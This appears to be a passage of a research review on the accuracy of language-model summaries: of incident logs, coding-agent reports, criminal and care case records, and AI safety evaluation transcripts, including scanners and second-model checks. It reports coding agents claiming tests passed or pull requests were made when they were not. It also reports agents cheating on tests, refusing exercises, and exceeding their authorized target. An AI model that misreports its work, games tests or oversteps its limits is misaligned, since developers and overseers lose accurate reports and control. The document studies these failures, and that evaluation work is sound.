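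From this description, GPT-5.2 wrote a program that generates the log and a reference summary of about 2,400 words. The summary could include only what the log would show. GPT-5.2 also checked its own output, and the researchers accepted an item only after several clean checks in a row. When they planted errors in accepted items, the checker caught 98 percent of them.

One 43,368-line log recreates a 2016 outage at Buildkite, a company that runs automated software builds. An overloaded database made the web servers fail their health checks, so the system stopped sending visitors to them. It launched replacement servers, but these could not start properly because they needed a version number from the website that was down. The log doesn't show what overloaded the database, and the reference summary doesn't give a cause.

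Each agent received a log, a Python tool for searching it and the same instructions. It had to describe the system, divide the incident into phases, and give a diagnosis with evidence and a level of certainty. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the agent's summary with the reference on seven points, including the diagnosis, the progression of the incident and the supporting evidence. Each judge gave an overall grade from 0 (a different story) to 1 (a full substitute for the reference), and the final score is the average of the two grades.

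GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.73. A score of 0.75 corresponds to a summary that has the same main story with only minor flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5, scored 0.49. All of these models are older than the strongest models of December 2026.

The best models scored close to 1 for diagnosis, but usually only 0.7 to 0.8 for how the incident progressed and for supporting evidence. In the GPT-5.4 summaries with the weakest support, the model had mostly omitted or misread the evidence that mattered most in the reference. In the Buildkite case, a summary could correctly identify the database as the cause but leave out why the replacement servers failed. An engineer who relied on it might fix the database but not the flaw that prolonged the outage.

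GPT-5.4 searched the logs instead of reading them line by line. In ten runs that the team examined, it began with overviews, such as counts of errors and message types and the number of lines per minute, and then looked up selected lines. On a sample of 30 incidents, it scored 0.58 with five uses of the Python tool and 0.71 with 50, so it could work out much of what happened from a few broad searches. But such searches can miss an important line that looks routine. In the Buildkite log, a change to the database connections shortly before the recovery is labeled INFO, as are ordinary page visits.

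### Whether the scores apply to real outages

The synthetic logs are tidier than real ones. Each covers only the parts of a system needed to explain the incident, and they average about 27 message types per log. One of the real logs the team used for comparison, from Mac computers, had 626. The synthetic systems also change abruptly from one phase to the next, while a real failure may build up gradually. Both differences probably make the synthetic incidents easier to summarize.

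The evaluation is also limited because the judges had no access to the logs. If a reference omits a real clue, an agent gets no credit for finding it, and GPT-5.2 sometimes penalized harmless extra details. GPT-5.2 also wrote the references, which might favor other OpenAI models. The team added Claude as a second judge partly to reduce such bias, and the two judges ranked the models almost identically, but both relied on GPT-5.2's references.

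The judges responded to meaning more than wording. They gave an average score of 0.99 to reworded references and 0.17 to references that kept most of the words but changed the meaning. One person also graded 25 summaries, covering five incidents and five models, against the actual logs.

| Model | Score on all 90 incidents | Judges' score on five incidents | Human score on the same five | Cost per incident |
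|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.95 | $2.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (low effort) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (medium effort) | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.35 | $0.06 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.20 | $0.25 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.10 | $0.02 |

The human and the judges ranked the models in the same order, but the human gave GPT-5.4 a much higher score. The human used fewer and more lenient criteria, which may explain much of the gap. A score of 0.73 therefore doesn't mean that 73 percent of a summary is correct.

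The team also ran some of the models on 51 problems from OpenRCA, a test that uses data from real systems. GPT-5.4 at low effort, which had scored 0.67 on the synthetic logs, fully solved only 14 percent of them. On OpenRCA, a model must identify the exact time, component and cause of a failure, so the two scores measure different things. Still, a model that writes good summaries of synthetic outages may often fail to find the cause of a real one.

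In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) wrote 229 questions about 25 security incidents from training exercises. They checked the answers by hand against the original files instead of relying on model-written references, which makes the answers more reliable. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than older ones but still had a lot of room to improve. Because each question specifies what to look for, the test can't show what a model would leave out of a summary.

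### What coding agents leave out of their own reports

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short report of what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (September 2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these reports with logs of the agents' actions in 5,115 sessions with real developers. Most of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the agents ran on 15 model versions.

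Claude Haiku 4.5 split each report into separate claims. Simple text matching then linked each claim to at most one action, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command, and Haiku 4.5 decided the harder cases. On average, the reports referred to 9.4 percent of the actions in a session. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims.

Most of this gap arises because the reports are much shorter than the sessions they summarize. If each claim can match only one action, four claims can cover at most 6.8 percent of 59 actions. (The average is higher because reports on short sessions can cover a larger share.) A claim such as "updated the login tests" counts as one action even if the agent edited ten files. In the median session, the report referred to 5.1 percent of the actions, about three of 59, so most claims in a typical report probably matched something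 the agent had done.

An omission is harmful if the developer would have acted differently with the missing information. A report can leave out 40 routine file reads without harm, but leaving out a failed test or a deleted folder may do serious harm. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 1,148 potentially irreversible commands in the whole collection, or about one in every 310 actions. These included commands that delete folders or overwrite shared code. They did not measure how often the reports mentioned these commands, which would be a better test of harmful omission than the 9.4 percent.

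They checked whether reports were less complete when developers later changed or removed lines the agent had written. In those sessions, the share of actions left out was 1.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 2.5), after adjusting for session and report length. That is about one more missing action in a session of 59 actions. The paper's abstract states that completeness did not depend on later corrections, but the analysis found a small difference. The difference is too small to help a developer decide which reports to distrust. It also doesn't show that the omissions caused the corrections, since harder tasks may lead to both.

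Some reports also contained claims that the log did not support. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the text of test files without running any tests. Another claimed to have created a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) when it had only inspected the results of an automated test run and read some files.

The researchers could not reliably estimate how common unsupported claims were. They checked 99 claims by hand and found 63 unsupported, but simple text matching had already failed to link any of the 99 to an action, so the share is weak evidence about reports in general. Haiku 4.5 judged only 33 of the same claims unsupported and agreed with the human verdict on 56 percent of them, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its estimate for the full set.

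Reports may also describe what the agent planned instead of what it did, and a developer who knows the plan has little reason to question such a report. In 2,327 sessions with a stated plan, the report resembled the plan more and the log less as the agent's actions departed further from the plan (a correlation of 0.55). Part of this correlation may come from how the team measured it, because a log with few kinds of action will match both the plan and the report poorly.

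### Whether serious facts survive in case summaries

Summaries of criminal cases and care records can affect how officials judge a person's risk or needs. *Evaluating LLM summarisation in high-risk, public-sector contexts* tests whether models keep key facts when they summarize documents such as sentencing remarks and offending histories. This 2025 page of results, by Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics, compares shoplifting cases with terrorism cases, using six small models from 2024 and 2025.

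Overall accuracy was 93 percent for shoplifting and 84 percent for terrorism. Accuracy here is the estimated chance that a summary includes a given fact from the answer key. It does not measure how serious the missing facts were or whether the summary contained false statements. The table shows the results by model, using two ways to decide whether a summary included a fact.

| Model | Shoplifting, exact match (%) | Terrorism, exact match (%) | Terrorism, similar wording (%) |
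|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 95.4 | 93.7 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.9 | 92.4 | 79.5 |
| Grok 3 mini | 99.9 | 92.4 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.1 | 86.0 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.6 | 71.8 | 60.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77.1 | 69.4 | 67.8 |

The figures in the last column should not be lower than those in the column before, because any exact match is also similar enough to count. The two methods must therefore differ in some other way, perhaps in which facts they cover. The overall figure for terrorism is 84 percent with one method and 74 percent with the other, so the size of the gap between the two kinds of case is uncertain.

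The page also describes terrorism summaries as about 40 percent as likely as shoplifting summaries to include any given fact, which misreads an odds ratio. With exact matching, the odds of including a fact are about 13 to 1 for shoplifting and 5 to 1 for terrorism, so the terrorism odds are about 40 percent of the shoplifting odds. The corresponding probabilities are 93 and 84 percent, which makes a terrorism summary about 91 percent as likely to include a fact.

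The difference could still matter in practice, because the share of missing facts is about twice as high for terrorism (16 percent) as for shoplifting (7 percent). If a case has ten key facts and the model omits each one independently, a summary would include all ten in about 47 percent of shoplifting cases and 18 percent of terrorism cases.

The results don't show that models drop facts because the facts are serious. The terrorism documents may be longer or contain more complicated facts, and the page doesn't describe the documents or facts in enough detail to tell. A better test would label each fact by how much it matters to public safety and compare facts within the same case.

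Care records provide better evidence that models can leave out important details in a consistent direction. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, created male and female versions of real assessments of 617 older people in London. Llama 3 treated the two versions alike, but Google's Gemma mentioned health problems less often for women. Both models date from 2024.

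In one pair, Gemma wrote that the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and that the woman had "health complications". The second phrase is true, but a care manager can no longer tell from it what the woman needs. Across all the models, including two older ones, Rickman found only 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million checks, so the differences came mainly from omission.

Models may have more trouble when it takes professional judgment to decide what is important. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), Moon, Tamura and colleagues worked with a Canadian child welfare agency to track families' progress through caseworkers' notes. Llama 3.1 helped with simpler tracking but missed developments that a trained social worker would recognize. Few tools in use have had even this much public testing. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and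 justice policy brief* (2026) found public evaluations of only seven of the 45 AI tools it counted in the justice system.

### How one event becomes a trend and another disappears

Models can easily miss a serious event when the rest of the record is normal. In one case from *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026), a patient's systolic blood pressure reached 177, above the alert threshold of 140, but the model's summary for that day described blood pressure as "within normal limits". *Gavel* (2026), a test of summaries of long legal cases, found that the top five models had the most trouble with rare items such as settlements, which appeared in 8 of 100 cases.

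Suppose a company has 40 incident reports about its customer service agent from the past year. Six teams each filed a report about the same outage in March, when the agent stopped responding. Four other reports describe separate outages, eight describe wrong refunds and 21 describe various minor problems. The last one describes the agent permanently deleting a customer's backups.

Six of the 40 reports describe the same outage in March, so the reports cover only 35 events. A model that counts reports would write that outages were the most common problem, with 10 reports (25 percent), ahead of wrong refunds with eight (20 percent). But wrong refunds account for eight of the 35 events (23 percent) and outages for only five (14 percent), so the company would prioritize the wrong problem. Each of the six reports on the March outage may still add useful details, as a trial's follow-up paper can.

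The same summary might omit the deletion because it happened only once, or include it under "occasional data handling issues". A summary that omits it still covers 39 of 40 reports, or 97.5 percent. But suppose each of the other 34 events took two hours to fix, 68 hours in total, while rebuilding the lost data took 600. The omitted report then accounts for about 90 percent of the time lost.

Random omissions also favor events with many reports. Suppose a model drops half of the reports at random, which is about the share of studies that the best *MetaSyn* systems lost. At least one of the six reports of the March outage then has a 98 percent chance of surviving (1 − 0.5⁶), while the single report of the deletion has a 50 percent chance. Repeated runs would not help if the model always leaves out problems that occurred only once.

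Grouping the reports by date and affected system before counting them would fix the first error. To address the second, the model could answer the same questions about every report, such as what the worst consequence was and whether anyone could undo it. *Gavel* tested a similar method, in which a model reads a case piece by piece and updates a checklist as it goes. This method's recall was about 75 percent, 28.2 percentage points higher than the average for the top five models' summaries.

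A quarter of the checklist information was still missing, and finding it can take a lot of reading. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that flags source sentences that a medical summary may have wrongly left out. The system flagged 26 to 29 percent of the sentences in two sets of shorter texts, but 62 to 72 percent in longer texts with more condensed summaries. At 62 percent, someone checking the company's 40 reports would have to reread the equivalent of about 25.

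## Summaries of AI safety evaluations

AI safety evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer system, and whether it tends to misbehave. Each test run produces a transcript, and evaluators increasingly use language models to read the transcripts. The findings go into published reports, which other people may combine, with or without a model's help, into a broader judgment of how safe an AI system is. Both reading the transcripts and combining the reports can introduce errors.

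### Why evaluators use models to read transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, produces thousands of transcripts in its automated evaluations. In a 2025 case study, it analyzed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, that each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking exercises. Many of the transcripts were longer than 10,000 words. If they averaged 10,000 words, one person would need about two years of full-time work to read them all.

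Evaluators usually report a pass rate, such as the share of exercises a model solved, but this doesn't show how the model succeeded or why it failed. One model, which UK AISI calls B4 to hide its identity, refused to do the exercise in about 30 percent of its attempts. It typed its refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it called some 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Those refusals count as failures in the pass rate, though they don't show whether B4 could have solved the exercise. For example, if a model succeeds in 35 percent of its attempts and refuses in 30 percent, it has succeeded in half of the attempts in which it didn't refuse (0.35 / 0.70).

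Two models with the same pass rate may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. The agents' own reports don't reliably show these differences, because coding agents report only a small share of what they do.

UK AISI first noticed B4's refusals when its researchers read a sample of failed attempts. To see how common such problems were, they looked at the length of the transcripts, searched for key phrases and had a language model label some of the messages. They did not check those labels, which they list as a limitation.

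*Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, UK AISI's own short account of the study, appears to attribute one model's results to two. It reports that one agent refused in 10 percent of its attempts and that another triggered the developer's policy warning in 30 percent. In the full study, both figures belong to the same model, B5 (10 and 31 percent). The short account also omits B4's much higher refusal rate. Nothing suggests that a language model wrote the account, but a model that relied on it would repeat the error.

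### Building and checking a scanner

A scanner is an automated method for finding a pattern in transcripts, using either a keyword search or a language model. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, April 2026) describes how to build one. The guide is joint work by UK AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the evaluation group METR and others. Its main example is a scanner for refusals in hacking exercises.

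The team removed incomplete runs, put the remaining transcripts in a database with consistent labels, and read a sample. Some agents had declined to take key steps, calling them too dangerous. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few of these refusals but missed those worded differently.

The team then wrote a prompt for a language model to sort each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an open refusal, or persistent refusal. In early runs, the language model sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so the team clarified the instructions.

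A researcher labeled transcripts by hand to check the scanner. On 400 of them, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose the correct category out of four 99 percent of the time. The guide names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but credits the score to Claude Sonnet 4, so it isn't clear which achieved it. The check also revealed agents that gave up and claimed the exercise was unsolvable. The team added these cases to the definition of avoidance and reran the scanner on the same hand-labeled transcripts.

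The guide describes no final test on fresh transcripts, and nearly all the evaluations that Lai and colleagues surveyed also lacked this safeguard. Refusals are fairly easy to recognize, so the high score may not carry over to subtler behavior.

Dubois and colleagues recommend that evaluators also check transcripts the scanner did not flag, since otherwise they can't measure what it misses. They suggest making the scanner cite the relevant messages, because scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. They advise repeating the check whenever the model behind the scanner changes. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 for one such scanner and found that the choice of model mattered.

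CAISI (2025) had too many transcripts to search by hand for agents that cheated on tests, so three models read each one and rated their confidence in any cheating from 1 to 10. CAISI reported the cases with an average rating of at least 5. Under this rule, a case rated 9, 3 and 2 would go unreported despite one model's high confidence. Averaging also can't remove an error that all three models share.

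### False alarms and misses

Scanners give much worse results on harder targets than on refusals. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners for four flaws that can make a test result misleading: an agent might find the answer without doing the task or have a good chance of guessing it, a tool might be broken, or the instructions might leave the required answer format unclear. In July 2026, the team ran each scanner on GPT-5.4 and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and compared the flags with human judgments.

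In this table, "found" is the share of flawed transcripts that the scanner flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of sound transcripts that it flagged. In the last two columns, a transcript counts as flagged if either model flagged it.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4, found (%) | GPT-5.4, false alarms (%) | Sonnet 4.6, found (%) | Sonnet 4.6, false alarms (%) | Either, found (%) | Either, false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
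| Answer available to the agent | 70 | 16 | 42 | 5 | 75 | 20 |
| Answer easy to guess | 93 | 14 | 44 | 6 | 93 | 17 |
| Broken tool | 74 | 11 | 17 | 8 | 78 | 17 |
| Unclear answer format | 25 | 3 | 45 | 11 | 61 | 13 |

The two models had the same F1 score (0.50) for available answers, but GPT-5.4 missed 30 percent of the cases and Sonnet 4.6 missed 58 percent. Some estimates are also very uncertain because few transcripts had the flaw. For example, the 74 percent for broken tools has a 95 percent confidence interval of 42 to 100 percent.

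Many false alarms came from missing context. The scanners flagged almost every transcript from one hacking test for giving the agent access to hidden information, although finding such information is part of the task. They also found real flaws. In one research task, an agent was supposed to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting graph, but it read the labels in the plotting code and never ran the programs.

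The human judgments are an imperfect standard. The reviewers could see the scanners' output while grading, so they may have agreed with it too readily. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding this output. If the scanner and the reviewer both missed a flaw, the transcript counted as sound.

False alarms can badly distort a summary when a flaw is rare. The scores for broken tools imply that about 3 percent of the 895 transcripts, or roughly 25, had them. GPT-5.4 would find about 19 of those and wrongly flag about 96 others. Only one flag in six would be right, and a report that counted every flagged transcript as having broken tools would put the share at 13 percent instead of 3.

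An evaluator who knows the scanner's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share found − false alarm rate)

The corrected share of broken tools is (0.128 − 0.11) / (0.74 − 0.11), or about 3 percent. This correction works only if the error rates also hold for the new test, and Mohl and colleagues found that they varied a great deal between tests. If the false alarm rate were 13 percent instead of 11, the same number of flags would be consistent with no broken tools.

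A scan with no flags is also easy to overinterpret. If a flaw affects 5 percent of transcripts and the scanner finds half of the cases, each transcript has a 2.5 percent chance of a correct flag, and the chance of getting none in 120 transcripts is 0.975^120, or about 5 percent. Mohl and colleagues therefore estimate that ruling out a 5 percent rate takes at least about 120 transcripts, or 75 for a human reviewer who finds 80 percent of cases. Some of the behaviors that matter most for safety may occur in one attempt in 1,000 or even less often. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000, the same scanner would need about 6,000 transcripts without a flag, nearly as many as UK AISI had in its whole case study.

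### When a score loses its test setup

People who compare models usually work from published scores, and a common risk is mixing up results from different test conditions. The 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3, which measures capability rather than safety, are a good example. The test puts agents in unfamiliar puzzle games without telling them the rules or the goal.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups ARC Prize uses for its test. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup uses a "provider adapter" with features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, these features carry hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories.

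GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the adapter. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the year's results. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the standard setup, with 79 percent according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and 81.2 percent according to Faisal.

A model that compiles a table from these sources and omits the setup might list 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, which would put Astra 21 points ahead. On the standard setup, Astra is about 9 points behind. As with the SELECT2 figures, checking each number against its source would not reveal the mistake.

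ARC Prize's policy is to report the two setups separately and label each result. But its *Results* table gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the setup.

| Model | Standard setup (%) | Provider adapter (%) | Score in the results table (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 | 100.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 or 81.2 | not stated | 97.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 | 99.95 |
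| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 | 97.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | not stated | 7.78 |

Claude Fable 5.2's score in the last column is far above its standard score, so it probably comes from an adapter too. GPT-5.6 Sol's score matches the 7.8 percent that The Decoder, a news site, reports for the standard setup. The column therefore seems to mix adapter and standard scores. A reader would conclude that OpenAI's models improved by 92 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but the standard scores rose by 55.

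ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models under the same conditions, and the adapter to see how well each model does with its developer's own tools. A synthesis can use either, as long as the scores it compares come from the same setup.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports how often models went beyond their authorized target in a test where tasks were difficult or impossible. The rate was 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" and 0 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The sentence giving these figures doesn't specify whether GPT-6 Astra had safeguards. If it did, they may account for part of the drop. If a summary reports only that the rate "fell from 48 percent to zero," its readers won't know to check whether safeguards differed between the two models.

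### Test details that reports leave out

Developers' reports sometimes omit details that a synthesis needs. STREAM is a checklist of what developers should disclose when they test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies it to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

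Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only partly. No report met the other seven, even partly. None gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers tried to get the best performance from the model, or a concrete result that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

The reports also omitted different information. All three used a version of the same virology test, but the Gemini report gave margins of error without scores for human experts, while the other two gave human scores without margins of error. A model comparing the three in a table would have to leave some cells blank, which models seldom did in the neuroimaging test of data extraction.

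Filling a gap in one source with data from another can conflate results that aren't comparable. Reed and colleagues added published human scores to the Gemini results and found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the others. But Reed and colleagues note beside their chart that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did. A synthesis that copied the scores without this note would make the model look better against experts than the evidence supports.

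Whether a model appears to have improved can depend on the version of the test. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test, using questions with one correct choice. When the test's developers later had both models pick every correct choice, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI named the question format in its report but didn't explain that the easier format might hide a difference. A model summarizing the report could accurately write that o3 was no better than o1 on this test, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the risk had not grown.

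These three reports came out before STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time. Many other reports from the same period probably disclosed less, and later ones may disclose more.

### Evidence that the public cannot see

A developer may also withhold evidence, for example to protect its security. Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR examined this claim in October in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR had access to examples that the public version of the risk report left out, and these led it to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

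A model that read the whole public version and copied every fact correctly would therefore have judged the monitoring too favorably. Using a stronger model or repeating the run would not help, because the examples aren't in any document the model could read. The model could find METR's opinion in the published review but could not check the examples behind that opinion.

The review could also lead to false consensus. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, so a summary could correctly state that METR and Anthropic agree. But METR reached this view mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training, and that reason will weaken as models become more capable. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Treating the report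 and the review as two independent findings of low risk would also partly count the same evidence twice, since METR was assessing Anthropic's evidence.

Withheld evidence doesn't always change a report's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Including such statements in a synthesis shows readers which judgments they can check against the public record. If a developer's report has no such statement and no outside reviewer has seen the full version, readers can't tell whether the missing material matters.

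### What has not been tested

There seems to be no published test in which a model synthesizes a set of AI safety evaluations and experts check the result, as *MetaSyn* does for meta-analyses. The scanner studies mostly test labels on single transcripts, and a scanner that labels transcripts well may still describe them badly. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for following long agent runs, notes about its October results that agreement on how to label the phases of a run does not show that the tool's written descriptions are accurate.

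Nobody has measured how often a model summarizing thousands of transcripts leaves out the one serious incident, or how often it omits the test setup when comparing safety scores. It is also unclear whether models detect when a report lacks a necessary detail, or whether they count a developer's report and a review of it as independent evidence. Error rates from medical reviews are only a rough guide, because medical trials report their methods in a more standard form and reviewers have more published studies to compare.

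Researchers could test some of this with existing documents. They could give a model two safety reports that used different setups, remove the description of the setup from one, and see whether the model still ranks the systems. An outside reviewer with access to both the full and redacted versions of a risk report could have the same model summarize each, then measure how much the withheld passages change the model's conclusion.

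## Checks by a second model and by human readers

Checking can stop an error from reaching the later stages of a synthesis, but a second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 percent of the errors in a table. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of the errors get past both (0.10 × 0.10). If they always miss the same errors, 10 percent still get past both.

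Real checkers usually fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of errors that both miss as

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With two miss rates of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.3, both checkers miss 3.7 percent of the errors.

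In the earlier example of 40 copied numbers, each with a 93 percent chance of being right, the table had only a 5 percent chance of containing no errors. A checker that corrects 90 percent of the errors, and never changes a right number, raises that chance to 76 percent. A second such checker raises it to 97 percent if the two checkers' misses are independent and to 90 percent if the misses have a correlation of 0.3, but adds nothing if both miss the same errors. Checking can therefore limit compounding even when the checkers miss some of the same errors. But it only corrects numbers in the table and can't recover reports that the search missed or the screening wrongly excluded.

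### Errors that models share

Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models accept the same false claim. They used 15 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families, with built-in reasoning turned off. In most tests, each claim came with an opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", so exactly one of the two was true.

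On average, two models both accepted 30.2 percent of the false claims. Correcting for their general tendency to answer yes lowered this to 13.3 percent. If the models' errors had been independent, the figure would have been 9.3 percent, so their individual inaccuracy mattered more than the correlation between their errors.

On three of the datasets, typically 8 to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. On a set of simple factual statements, less than 3 percent were. These shares are high partly because half of all the claims tested were false. If 90 percent of the claims in a synthesis are right, and two checkers both accept all of the right claims and 13.3 percent of the wrong ones, only about 1.5 percent of the accepted claims are wrong.

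A common recommendation is to choose a second checker from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. On average, the second classifier exposed only about two fifths of the better classifier's errors.

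The formula shows why using a second checker from a different model family helps so little. If both checkers miss 10 percent of errors, lowering the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of errors that both miss from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a second checker that misses only 5 percent reduces that share to 2.9 percent, so a more accurate second checker can help more than one from a different family.

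Adding more checkers also helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that a panel of nine frontier models provided about as much information as two independent votes. The formula for dependent sources gives the same result for nine judges if the errors of any two have a correlation of about 0.44.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and also that 61 is smaller than 72, both have made an error. After correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, cases where both models contradicted themselves revealed between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. The rest were harder to detect because at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers were consistent with each other.

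Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, found shared errors among models from four companies. In early 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 each answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, such as whether a script runs from right to left. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, or 5.7 percent. If the models' errors were independent and the questions equally hard, each model would have had to be wrong about 49 percent of the time, almost as often as by guessing, to produce that many shared errors.

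The models mostly erred in the same direction, attributing features to scripts that lacked them 3.9 times as often as they missed real ones. Of the 172 shared errors, 75 were about whether a script had a religious use. Some of those may reflect disagreement about what counts as religious use, but the other 97 were about different features. Fukui attributes the pattern to the text that all the models learned from.

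The models answered from memory, but a checker of a synthesis can usually read the sources. The result is therefore most relevant when a model fills a gap in the evidence with background knowledge, because a second model may have the same wrong belief and miss the error.

### Two or more models for extraction and screening

In practice, a second model catches some errors. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 48 items from each of eight studies of repeat knee ligament surgery in children. GPT-5.2 got 328 of the 384 items fully right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 326. According to the counts in the paper's results table, at least one model was fully right on 339 items (88 percent). The abstract gives 365 (95 percent), which those counts don't support.

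Gemini, the second model, gave a fully right answer on only 11 of the 56 items that GPT-5.2 got wrong or partly wrong, and someone would still have to determine which model was right. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 items and Gemini on 21, and both were wrong on 15 of the same items. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 1.4 items (25 × 21 / 384). The correlation between their errors was about 0.63, perhaps because some items were hard for any reader.

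On another 28 items, both answers were only partly right, usually because they left out a detail, and the paper counts these as agreement. A reviewer who checked only the disagreements would miss these 28, along with any of the 15 on which both models gave the same wrong answer. The test covers only eight papers, and the surgeon in training who graded the answers knew that models had produced them.

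The effect of a second model on screening depends on how the two models' decisions are combined. Suppose two models each independently miss 20 percent of the eligible studies. Keeping every study that either model accepts loses only 4 percent of the eligible ones, while keeping only those that both accept loses 36 percent. The first rule also keeps more irrelevant studies. Combining the *MetaSyn* systems' lists this way would recover many dropped studies but reduce precision by an unknown amount.

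Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, tested a stricter rule. The software accepts a decision only if all three models agree, and a person decides the rest. The table compares this rule with a simple majority vote on six sets of abstracts. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Abstracts | Models | All three agreed (%) | Recall, majority vote (%) | Recall where all agreed (%) | Precision, majority vote (%) | Precision where all agreed (%) |
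|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama | 79 | 96 | 97 | 88 | 96 |
| 132 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama | 57 | 100 | 100 | 46 | 64 |
| 173 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama | 61 | 81 | 85 | 91 | 100 |
| 1,998 | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 | 82 | 84 | 88 | 89 | 93 |
| 471 | GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet | 85 | 92 | 98 | 78 | 92 |
| 2,499 | GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet | 82 | 93 | 99 | 58 | 84 |

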